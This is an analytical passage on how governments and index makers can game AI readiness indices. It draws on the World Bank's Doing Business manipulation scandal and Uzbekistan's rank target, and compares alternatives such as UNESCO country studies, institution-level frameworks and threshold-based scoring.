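Suppose an index averages two scores out of 100, one for documents and one for capacity. A government starts at zero on both and has ten units of money to spend. Each unit buys 20 points for documents or 5 for capacity.

| How the government spends the money | Documents | Capacity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents first, then capacity | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Everything on capacity | 0 | 50 | 25 |

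The government with half the capacity gets two and a half times the score, even though it hasn't lied and the index has measured both of its scores correctly.

The geometric mean usually penalises lopsided scores, but it doesn't help here. Buying documents first gives 50 (the square root of 100 × 25), and no other way of dividing the money gives more. If the index used the minimum, the government would do best to spend two units on documents and eight on capacity, scoring 40 on each. Reducing the weight of documents would also work, but capacity would become the better buy only if documents counted for less than 20% of the total.

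A ministry may need an approved plan before it can hire anyone, so publishing the plan first is often sensible. In the first year, a government that does this looks the same as one that never intends to hire, and only later evidence can distinguish them.

An index's weights can also influence a government's spending, even if it publishes no empty documents. Under the weights inferred earlier for the Oxford Insights index, ten more points on AI Infrastructure add 2.5 points to the total, while ten more on Resilience, the pillar closest to safety preparedness, add only one. A government that wants a higher score therefore has reason to spend on computing first, unless a Resilience point costs much less to gain.

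### Who can distort a score, and how

| Route | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cheap indicators | Governments | Funding whatever costs least per point |
| Publishing documents without capacity | Governments | An incident plan for a response team that nobody has hired |
| Lobbying over method | Governments, or managers at the index maker | Asking for a formula that favours one country |
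| Altering data | Index makers, or the people who supply their data | Recording a shorter waiting time than the evidence supports |
| Conflict of interest | Index makers | Selling advice to a government and then scoring it |

Altering data always makes an index's figures false, but lobbying and conflicts of interest do not necessarily do so. Lobbying can improve the figures, since officials often know their own laws better than a foreign researcher does. A conflict of interest gives people a motive to distort scores, but they may not act on it. It matters most where scoring involves judgement, because a scorer can then favour a client without recording anything clearly untrue.

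### Rank targets can produce real reform

The best evidence on how governments respond to rankings comes from the World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In May 2012, Vladimir Putin issued a decree ordering his government to raise Russia from 120th place in 2011 to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Russia reached 28th in the final edition. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted India in the top 50, and it rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

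In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, with Rush Doshi, found that governments changed their business rules in response to the ranking, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy around it. India's effort involved several agencies over several years. In an earlier study, Kelley and Simmons found that countries became more likely to outlaw human trafficking when the US State Department graded them on it in a public report.

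A ranking can therefore change laws, which is a good reason to have one. It can also direct governments' effort to whatever the index covers. Doing Business took its data for China from Beijing and Shanghai alone, so China could have improved its score without changing anything for businesses in other cities. And a new law, whether on trafficking or AI, isn't evidence that anyone enforces it.

### How the World Bank altered its own ranking

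About 60 staff and consultants processed some 490,000 data points a year for Doing Business, which scored 190 countries on 41 indicators, according to the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Paul Romer, the Bank's former chief economist, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

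In 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how irregular figures had got into the 2018 and 2020 editions. The investigators collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) presents their findings.

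China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that this rank didn't reflect their reforms. The draft of the next edition put China 85th because, although its score had improved, countries ranked near it had improved more. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries for more capital and needed China's cooperation. In October 2017, shortly before publication, staff and managers considered several ways to raise China's rank.

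| Option | Result for China |
|---|---|
| Publish the figures as calculated | 85th |
| Add Hong Kong's data | 70th, but rejected for political reasons |
| Use the better of each country's two cities instead of an average | Higher score, but similar countries would rise too |
| Change three of China's data points | 78th, and published |

The first two attempts to help China involved changing the method, which anyone who read the methodology would have noticed. The team then looked for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and that it could change with little effect on other countries. A Chinese law on secured loans suited this purpose because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had a similar law. The team gave China more credit for this law and also changed its figures for starting a business and paying taxes. Together, the three changes added less than one point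 to China's score but raised it seven places in the ranking.

A draft of the 2020 edition named Jordan the most improved country, with Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was by then a director at the Bank, told the team to move Jordan out of first place. An employee he sent to Jordan to check its reforms reported that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by adding a point for legal rights and shortening the recorded time firms needed to deal with value added tax. It also changed the United Arab Emirates' figures, because its tax system was similar to Saudi Arabia's.

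In the same edition, Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and its place among the top improvers because Djankov ordered the team to leave out three of its reforms. He suspected the country's government of pressuring the local businesspeople who answered the Bank's questionnaires, though the team checked and confirmed most of the reforms. He also brought forward a change in how the Bank scored the protection of minority shareholders after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Djankov told the investigators that leaving out the reforms was correct and that the new method was more accurate, but he conceded that he might have introduced it too early.

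### Who was responsible

Machen and colleagues conclude that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and later head of the IMF, and Djankov, then her adviser, pressed staff to change China's data. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement in which Georgieva said she "disagrees fundamentally" with the findings about her role. She also denied asking Djankov to get involved, and he denied any part in revising the report. The investigators believed the staff who contradicted them, partly because emails and building access records supported the staff's account.

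Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pushed for a change of method. The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered anyone to falsify data. He said his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction. In October 2021, the IMF's board reviewed the case and decided the evidence didn't conclusively show that Georgieva had acted improperly.

Machen and colleagues add that their report doesn't imply misconduct by Chinese or other government officials. China's complaints about its rank helped create the pressure, but such complaints are ordinary diplomacy, and it was people at the Bank who made the changes.

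### Why the Bank's controls failed

The Bank had three internal reviews for each figure. For the 2018 edition, staff failed to complete them properly for 37% of the entries they should have checked before circulating the draft. By the 2020 edition, the failure rate had fallen to one entry in 2,221, but better paperwork for the draft didn't protect the final figures. The Bank's auditors identified nine data irregularities in the two editions, five of which had passed all three reviews.

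The reviewers worked for the people who were applying the pressure. Of 15 team members the auditors interviewed, nine reported pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had done so. Those eight reported the irregularities to management in June 2020, after Djankov had left. Many had been afraid of losing their jobs, and some on short contracts could also have lost the right to stay in the United States.

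The Bank also sold advice to governments it ranked. Saudi Arabia had bought a good deal of it, some of it on subjects that Doing Business scored. In January 2019, Djankov predicted in a speech there that the Bank's advice would bring large gains in the next edition. Machen and colleagues list the contracts and the speech among his possible motives, though they don't prove that either was decisive. The Bank had already stopped Doing Business staff from advising governments on the indicators they scored. But the Bank as a whole still benefited when a client's score rose, because this made its advice look effective.

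The Bank paused the report in August 2020 and closed it on 16 September 2021. In its closure statement, World Bank (2021) promised a new approach to assessing business conditions. The first edition of the successor, Business Ready, came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, and it scores regulations, public services and how efficiently firms can operate. The Bank publishes the detailed data and its procedures so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. It no longer publishes an overall country ranking, which was the number China complained about, but a government can still lobby over its score on one topic.

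### Uzbekistan's target

Uzbekistan is the clearest example of a government that has made its rank in an AI index a policy goal. Its October 2024 AI strategy sets a goal of reaching the top 50 of the Oxford Insights index by 2030, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan adopts AI technology development strategy* (2024). The strategy also includes targets of ten research laboratories and AI products and services worth $1.5 billion.

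Uzbekistan ranked 87th in 2023, 70th in 2024 and 62nd in 2025, according to gov.uz's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025). Oxford Insights has been advising the government since 2024. A government announcement, gov.uz's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026), describes the rise as "following" this cooperation. It lists strategic documents on AI ethics, public procurement and data exchange among the cooperation's results, and mentions that the firm may open a local office.

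The announcement clearly suggests a link between the advice and the rise, but it doesn't quite state that one caused the other. In August 2026, the president's office reported the same 25-place rise in *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem*. It credited the country's own work in recent years and didn't mention the firm. The dates don't show whether the advice caused the rise either. The country gained 17 of the 25 places in the 2024 edition, in the year the cooperation began and the strategy came out. It gained the other eight when Oxford Insights changed the index's question and indicators.

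Uzbekistan's scores are highest where documents probably count most. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index* reports 80.5 for Policy Capacity and 79.13 for Governance, compared with 45.87 for AI Infrastructure and 39.61 for Resilience. (Trend gives 88.50 for Policy Capacity, but only 80.5 reproduces the published total of 54.69 under the inferred weights.)

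Full marks for Policy Capacity and Governance would raise Uzbekistan's corrected total from 56.1 to about 61. Iida and colleagues rank New Zealand 38th with 61.23, so if other countries' scores didn't change, Uzbekistan could probably reach the top 50 without adding any computers or trained engineers.

This weakness in the index doesn't show that Uzbekistan is exploiting it. Many other countries have the same pattern of scores. Uzbekistan is also spending money on computing equipment, which a document can't replace. The president's office says that it has put $24 million of equipment into operation, and that users were taking up 90% of a new supercomputer's capacity within a month. Officials have proposed another $70 million for expansion.

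Scores from an index that gives little credit for AI documents would help check whether Uzbekistan's rise was real. Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan ranks lowest in Central Asia in global AI readiness index* (2024) reported that the country tied for 123rd in what appears to be the IMF's index. But the IMF's scores are for 2023, before most of the rise, so they can't be used for this check.

### Advice and scoring at the same firm

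Oxford Insights offers governments help with strategy, delivery and evaluation. Its chief executive writes in the 2025 index report that the firm has supported many governments in their work on AI. The report's advisory council includes an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme and a director at AI Singapore, and the index ranks both countries.

A rank target or an advisory contract doesn't prove manipulation. The World Bank case is strong because investigators had emails, access records and staff who admitted changing figures. No comparable evidence has come to light about Oxford Insights or any other maker of an AI readiness index. The firm might have raised Uzbekistan's score just by giving good advice. People who know a government well may also score it more accurately than strangers.

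The firm still has a motive much like the World Bank's, because it looks more successful when its clients' scores rise. An adviser who also writes the index knows which documents earn points. To judge how serious this is, an outsider would need to know which governments pay the firm, whether their advisers can see or discuss a draft score, and who has to approve a late change.

Someone with a list of the firm's clients could also compare their progress with that of countries that started at a similar rank and didn't hire the firm. If the clients gained mainly on indicators that the firm's own researchers judge, rather than on statistics from outside bodies, that would deserve investigation. Good advice about which policies to write could also explain that pattern.

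### Other signs of gaming in AI

Levy Yeyati argues that governments have begun to "invest for the index". One of his examples is Saudi Arabia, whose national strategy sets a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI and the top 10 in open data. Iida and colleagues ranked the country 15th in 2025.

This proves only that the government wants a high rank, and there is some independent evidence that Saudi officials do use AI. In the survey of public servants discussed earlier, Saudi Arabia came first of ten countries. Zawya reports that 84% of the Saudi respondents had received training in AI tools, but half said that it focused more on compliance than on practical skills. An index that counted trained officials would accurately give the country nearly full marks, but it would not measure whether they had learned practical skills.

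Levy Yeyati also reports that several Latin American governments have published AI strategies, often in English, to become more visible in indices such as Oxford Insights', even when they had almost no money to carry out the strategies. This is the closest AI case to the documents-first strategy in the example. He rightly calls the evidence anecdotal. A strategy in English might equally be meant for foreign investors, and a small budget may grow. A better study would check whether governments that published strategies just before an index's deadline spent less on them afterwards than governments that published at other times.

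There is good evidence that governments set rank targets, and fair evidence that some indices make publishing documents an easy way to meet them. The evidence that governments deliberately publish empty documents for this purpose is weak. There seems to be no evidence of altered data in an AI index, but that doesn't rule it out, because the changes to Doing Business 2018 stayed hidden from the public for almost three years.

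### Outside audits

Machen and colleagues recommended regular audits by people outside the Doing Business team, written rules for changing data and method, and publication of the underlying data. Publishing data lets outsiders find arithmetic mistakes, such as the totals in the Sentience Readiness Index that don't match their category scores. But it doesn't reveal a false entry, since anyone who recalculated Saudi Arabia's score from the altered tax figure would have got the published result.

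A random check of the entries wouldn't have helped much either. The 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions together contained about 1.5 million data points. If each of the nine irregularities was a single data point, a random sample of 1,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

Checking late changes would have worked much better. Staff made only 112 changes to the three editions after circulating the drafts within the Bank. Nine of these lacked a properly documented reason, and staff later reported those same nine. An outside auditor with the power to ask for the reason behind every late change could have found all nine in a few weeks. Such an audit would be cheap for an AI index with 69 indicators, and it would also catch honest mistakes.

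But an auditor who sees only the final files can't detect pressure that began earlier. Staff need a safe way to report it to someone outside their chain of command. Such reports might have exposed the changes to China's data in 2017, before anyone altered the 2020 edition.

### Outcome measures and new indicators

Measuring outcomes makes it harder for governments to raise their scores with empty documents. A government can quickly publish an incident plan, but it can't easily fake its response time in an unannounced exercise that someone else runs. Governments can still distort outcome data that come from people in the country by pressuring local businesses or experts, even if Djankov's suspicions about Azerbaijan were wrong. Officials who know the date and scenario of an exercise can also rehearse for that one event.

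Index makers could also change the indicators often, so that governments don't know what to aim for. In the spending example, suppose the index scores documents in some editions and only capacity in the others, and the government can't predict which. Documents remain the better buy unless the index leaves them out more than 60% of the time. If it has to leave them out that often, it would be simpler to give documents less weight permanently.

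Frequent changes also make it harder to compare years, and they give managers a way to hurt a particular country, as when the rushed change to the minority shareholder scores hurt Azerbaijan. An index maker can reduce both problems by announcing changes a year ahead and publishing scores under the old and new methods side by side. But advance notice also gives governments time to work out which new points are easiest to gain.

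### Separating advice from scores

The World Bank's experience suggests that putting advisers and scorers in different teams isn't enough to prevent lobbying. Staff on the Bank's Doing Business report said that advisory staff lobbied them on behalf of the countries they advised. Machen and colleagues recommended keeping the rankings within the scoring team until the report was final, which would at least have made it harder to lobby over a country's rank.

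The strictest rule would be to stop ranking clients, but a firm with many government clients would then have to leave many governments out of its index. It could instead mark clients in the published table and have an outside panel score the indicators that require judgement. Evident, which ranks companies on AI, says in its published *Principles of Independence* that it relies only on public data, so at least a company can't raise its score through private assurances.

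### Credit only for what the public can check

Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), takes this idea further. It describes an index of how much influence AI developers give the people affected by their systems. A developer gets credit only for practices that leave dated, public evidence. Full marks require a document that shows who makes a decision, how the process works and what came of it. A public consultation earns nothing unless the developer also publishes how it responded. Press releases without such details and private promises to the scorers don't count.

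This makes empty documents more expensive. In the spending example, if a government had to publish the results of a real exercise before its incident plan earned any points, documents might cost as much per point as capacity, in which case the government would gain no advantage by buying documents first.

Averaging only the indicators with known evidence gives developers a new way to game the index, though, because they can raise their scores by publishing evidence of their strengths and hiding everything else. In the pilot, which used this method, OpenAI came first with 0.32 out of 1, but the team had found evidence for only about 40% of the indicators. Assuming similar coverage on all four pillars, OpenAI would score about 0.13 if the missing indicators counted as zero and 0.73 if they counted as full marks. Mushkani recommends the lowest of the three figures for buying decisions and safety-critical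 uses, which removes the advantage of hiding evidence.

The index also requires members of its governing council to disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of decisions about their own organisations, and it lets outsiders challenge a score in public. Mushkani acknowledges that a developer could still publish documents describing practices it doesn't follow. The index therefore gives more credit to independent audits than to a developer's own statements. Disclosing an incident doesn't reduce a developer's score, so developers have less reason to hide one.

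An index that relies on public evidence also gives no credit for safety abilities that governments have good reason to keep secret. Inspectors with security clearance could test these abilities and publish only whether the government passed, but readers would have to trust the inspectors.

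## Assessments that avoid a single score

Some assessments of AI readiness produce a decision about one AI system, a description of a country's strengths and gaps, or a written judgement instead of an overall score. Assessors can then say which missing safeguard matters most, which an average can't show. But the results are harder to compare, and governments can still influence them.

### One institution and one AI system

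Legara and two colleagues designed their Institutional Alignment Readiness framework to assess only whether a particular institution is ready to use a particular AI system at a particular scale. They based it on two AI tools in a large, unnamed national school system. All three work at the AI research centre of the Philippine education department.

One tool estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need a health check. The team collected its first data and built an early model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took more than six months longer, because the team had to negotiate access with each one and work around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have used the tool.

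The other tool analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. The team turned to it after dropping an earlier idea for lack of data. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels, a formal process for referring children to qualified staff, and a plan for continuing the work when leaders changed. The tool is still in a limited pilot.

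From these two projects, Legara and colleagues derived five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the institution needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Someone with authority to approve the system, trained operators, and a rollout that fits daily work | The tool is ready, but nobody approves it or schools miss the start of term |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Data that represent the people the system will serve, and rules for sharing them | The model looks good in development, but the data for wider use never arrive |
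| Human oversight capacity | Qualified people who can review results, overrule them and act on them | Human review exists only on paper |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot | The system stops working well when project funding ends |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, consent, and a way to contest results | Legal disputes delay or suspend the system |

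The dimensions depend on one another. The photograph project couldn't collect representative data until it had a legal basis for sharing information about children's health. If an index gave such a project 0 for law and 80 for data, the average of 40 would make it look nearly halfway ready, even though it couldn't start.

The assessment ends in one of three decisions: no-go, pilot only, or ready for broader deployment. If sharing the data would be illegal, the decision may have to be no-go. If there are too few trained operators, a pilot with tighter safeguards may be acceptable. Smaller gaps may need only monitoring during the rollout. Legara and colleagues want technical staff, compliance experts, frontline workers and an outside reviewer to make the assessment before any pilot, and to repeat it at each later stage.

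Without fixed cut-offs, the result depends a lot on who makes the assessment. A manager who has already promised the tool to a minister may decide that six trained operators are enough, while an outside reviewer might want sixty. A manager could also get around a "pilot only" decision by calling a rollout to 500 schools a pilot.

### What two cases can establish

The two projects show that a promising model can stall because the institution around it isn't ready, but not how often this happens. Both come from one school system, and Legara and colleagues chose the five dimensions based on what had held up these same projects, so it isn't surprising that the dimensions fit. Neither tool is widely used, so there is no successful case to compare. Other tools may have spread through the same schools despite the same gaps.

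The evidence is also uneven. Problems with data, oversight and law all delayed the photograph tool, but funding is hardly mentioned in either case, apart from the reviewers' request for a continuity plan. Legara and colleagues nevertheless call each of the five dimensions "independently necessary". Two stalled projects can't establish that, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their own statement that the cases don't justify firm rules about whether strengths can offset weaknesses.

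Technical and institutional problems can also be hard to separate. The photograph tool was held back partly because its training data covered too narrow a range of schools. A model trained on such data may be inaccurate at other schools, so the concern applies to the model as well as the institution.

Legara and colleagues say that independent teams would have to repeat the work in other sectors and countries before anyone could recommend the framework for general use. In a good test, these teams would assess several dozen planned systems, record their decisions before rollout, and check a year later which systems were working and which had caused harm.

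Assessing whether particular staff can check a particular system is useful in preparing for more capable AI. School staff who can check a tool that flags children for referral may be unable to check an AI agent that handles whole cases by itself. If a ministry replaced the tool with the agent, a national readiness score would stay the same, but this assessment would have to be redone.

### How UNESCO studies a country

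UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a method for assessing whole countries. In 2021 its 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI and asked for a way to see how ready each was to carry it out. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) covers five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological.

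A country can request a study, or UNESCO's field offices can help choose which country to study. An independent consultant or research organisation does most of the work, with a national team of officials, academics, businesses, civil society groups and UNESCO staff. The team holds a launch event with training, a workshop halfway through to deal with missing information, and another at the end to discuss a draft. UNESCO then publishes a country report with a roadmap drawn up in consultation with the government. The country can repeat the exercise later to measure its progress.

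The questions go further than those behind most indices. If a country has an AI strategy, the team also asks whether the strategy has a budget, a detailed plan and a body in charge, and whether anyone has checked that it works. A government that published a strategy only to gain points in an index would have little to report. The team should also explain whether a problem comes from a lack of money or skills or from political obstacles, since each needs a different response.

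Safety preparedness gets much less attention. The legal questions have headings for data protection, procurement and online safety, but no heading in the methodology covers severe accidents or losing control of an AI system.

UNESCO's report on India, published in February 2026, is a recent example. It took 18 months and five regional consultations with more than 600 people, according to UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*. An Indian official can learn very little about what to do next from the country's very different ranks on Stanford's index and the AGILE Index. The UNESCO report is more specific. Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness* cites its finding that smaller cities have yet to benefit fully from government schemes that provide computing power.

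People can still quote the most flattering numbers from a long report. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026) credits the country's AI sector with about 16% of the world's AI talent and more than 86,000 patents since 2010. Readers can learn little about ethics from either figure. The recommendations in the same article, such as "stronger legal frameworks", are much vaguer.

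The Indian government was also closely involved in its own assessment. UNESCO worked with the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme for developing AI, and launched the report with the IT ministry. Officials can supply information that outsiders would not find, but they can also argue for gentler wording, and readers of the final text can't tell whether they did.

The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 country assessments, with ten more under way, but neither ranks the countries nor combines their scores. It looks for patterns that recur across countries where AI is already arriving through procurement and suppliers' platforms. UNDP argues that an assessment at that stage should identify which conditions are holding a country back and where it is becoming dependent on others. The 26 countries aren't a representative sample, because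 their selection depended partly on which governments asked for an assessment.

### Levy Yeyati's adaptive framework

Levy Yeyati proposes something between a country study and an index. The assessment would cover the same foundations in every country: digital infrastructure, people's skills, the quality of institutions and economic stability. Each country would then choose one or more tracks to match its priorities.

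| Track | Examples of what it would measure |
|---|---|
| Innovation accelerator | How often AI research leads to a product, and whether researchers move to the country or leave |
| Economic transformation | The share of firms in each sector that use AI |
| Social resilience | How often independent auditors check high-risk systems |
| Development catalyst | How much faster public services become after adopting AI |

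A third part, for all countries, covers the capacity to adapt, including whether institutions change policies in response to evidence. Governments would set the weights after consulting businesses and civil society. The results would show each country's progress towards its own goals without ranking it against others. Regional organisations would help with the method but wouldn't score countries.

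Levy Yeyati argues that this removes the reason to "invest for the index", because Uruguay can improve its digital services without having to overtake Estonia, and no loan would depend on the result. The first point is correct but incomplete, since a government that picks its own track, weights and goals can pick ones it will easily meet. Levy Yeyati expects countries to join partly for the reputational benefits, which would still give them a reason to choose easy targets.

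Optional tracks also suit some subjects better than others. A country can reasonably decide not to compete in AI research, but it should still prepare for a dangerous AI system, especially if the harm could spread to its neighbours. The framework rightly puts resilience to crises in the part that applies to every country, but the sample indicators give almost no guidance on how to measure it.

The project has begun, but no pilot results seem to have been published by early December 2026. In March, the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) published a version of the paper that renamed the framework a "scorecard". According to the IDB's *Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026), the bank approved $600,000 for the project on 17 June and lists it as in implementation. DevelopmentAid's *Technical Assistance for the Design and Piloting of the Adaptive AI Readiness*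 (2026) shows that a $120,000 contract to design and pilot the scorecard has been awarded. It isn't clear whether any country has started using the scorecard.

One of the project's aims is to keep governments informed about the most advanced AI, an aim that was not prominent in the original proposal. This could make the scorecard more relevant to safety, depending on what governments do with the information.

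### A preparedness report for Europe

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a study from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, gives a written judgement of Europe's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The study concludes that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe isn't ready.

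Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. The lead author would need technical credibility and the highest political standing, and would work independently with a small team of experts. The report would be finished within about six months and then presented to the member states' leaders. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while staying sovereign, how its societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable.

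A report without a single score could include a judgement of whether Europe could use its strengths. For example, the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. An index could count this as a point in Europe's favour, but Negele and colleagues argue that political sensitivities limit how far Europe could use it as leverage to obtain access to foreign AI.

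Assessments without a single score could also show who would have to act. The European Union often needs consensus among its members, which slows its response to a crisis, and national governments hold many of the relevant powers over defence, intelligence and infrastructure. An index could give every member state full marks for having an emergency plan even if every plan assumed that someone else would make the decision.

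Most importantly, unlike the scores in existing indices, the judgement could depend on what AI can do and when. A report could say that an agency's current staff are enough for today's systems but not for ones that can do months of work without supervision, and that hiring would have to start two years before such systems arrive. It could also compare the consequences of preparing too early and too late, and say how certain its conclusions are.

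All this depends on a few people's judgement. Someone with enough standing to get the attention of every European leader probably has political allies and past decisions to defend. Critics could dispute the reasoning step by step, but they couldn't recalculate the conclusions with different weights, the way researchers have with indices. Japan and Brazil would have no equivalent reports for comparison unless they commissioned them. Safety would also have to compete for space with economic growth and sovereignty.

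The judgements would be easier to test if some of them were written as predictions. For example, "It would take the responsible authorities more than 48 hours to order a shutdown in three member states" could be checked in an exercise the following month, while "European coordination is inadequate" is hard to prove wrong.

### The case for one number

The main argument for a single score is that people notice it. Newspapers are more likely to report that their country has fallen ten places in a ranking than to summarise a 200-page country study. The response to Doing Business shows that this attention can change policy. There is no comparable evidence for AI country studies, most of which are too recent to have produced any.

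A single score also makes comparison easy. Even Levy Yeyati, one of the sharpest critics of composite indices, wants to keep one alongside his own adaptive framework. He would combine existing measurements into six pillars, show governments where they stand relative to similar countries, and then use the framework to decide how to respond. He warns that without the composite, country assessments could become too different to compare.

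Governments also find it harder to suppress a score they had no part in producing. Oxford Insights scores countries whether or not they agree, while UNESCO and UNDP need a government's cooperation. A government that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part, delay the work, or quote only the most favorable paragraph. But this advantage depends more on the index maker's independence than on the use of a single score. Outside experts could also publish a critical report without permission, and World Bank staff showed that a ranking can be quietly altered.

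A single score is also easier to test scientifically. Researchers could test the Global Health Security Index against the pandemic because it had given each country a score in advance. If it had consisted of 195 careful essays instead, its defenders could have found a sentence in most of them that seemed to predict what happened.

The US State Department's reports on human trafficking place countries in a few tiers instead of giving them precise scores, and the reports have led countries to change their laws. This suggests that a coarse public rating can be enough to get a government's attention.

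### Are the middle courses harder to game?

An index maker can publish pillar scores without a total, sort countries into tiers, give a range instead of a single figure, or set minimum thresholds. The earlier spending example, in which one government buys documents first and another spends everything on capacity, shows how these options differ.

| Format | Documents first | Capacity only |
|---|---|---|
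| Simple average | 62.5 | 25 |
| Pillar profile (documents and capacity) | 100 and 25 | 0 and 50 |
| Five tiers of 20 points | Second-highest | Second-lowest |
| Range, with 30% to 70% of the weight on documents | 47.5–77.5 | 15–35 |
| At least 30 for capacity | Fail | Pass |

A profile of pillar scores can show that a government has published documents without building capacity, but only if the two are scored in separate pillars. The Oxford Insights index seems to mix them in a single pillar, so its published pillar scores don't help much. A government can also advertise its best pillar and ignore the others. Publishing a profile therefore makes gaming easier to see for readers who check all the pillars, but it doesn't make gaming less rewarding.

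Small manipulations affect tiers less than ranks. The changes to China's data in Doing Business raised its rank, but changes that small wouldn't move most countries to another tier. However, a country just below a boundary has more to gain from one extra point, and ordinary variation in the scoring may be enough to change its tier, as in the Sentience Readiness Index. If the tiers come from a total that rewards documents, commissioning documents is still the cheapest way to move up.

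A range discourages people from making too much of a small lead, but it doesn't stop gaming and can make a misleading result look more reliable. In the example, the two ranges don't overlap, so the government with half the capacity appears ahead under any reasonable weights. A range that covers missing evidence is more useful. If buyers or regulators rely on its lower end, as Mushkani recommends for AI developers, institutions no longer benefit from hiding bad news.

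Only the threshold changes how the government in the example has to spend its budget. To pass, it must move one unit from documents to capacity, which gives it 80 for documents and 30 for capacity. This is a small improvement, and once capacity reaches 30, the government has no reason to add more unless the index also rewards it for doing so.

*The Deployable AI Index* (2026), from the health non-profit Jhpiego, combines both approaches for health systems. It turns eight factors, including people, protection and economics, into a score between 0 and 1, but adds safety gates that depend on the stage of deployment. A hospital might have to meet a modest standard to try a system on one ward and a stricter one to use it throughout the hospital. The gates can prevent a good budget from making up for poor protection of patients, and the stages give the hospital a reason to keep improving.

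A threshold is only as reliable as the evidence used to judge whether a government meets it. If a government can pass by submitting an organisation chart, the threshold will be no harder to game than an average. It would be harder to game if the government had to get a shutdown order to the right companies within six hours, in an exercise whose date it didn't know, because passing would require much of the capacity that the threshold is meant to guarantee.
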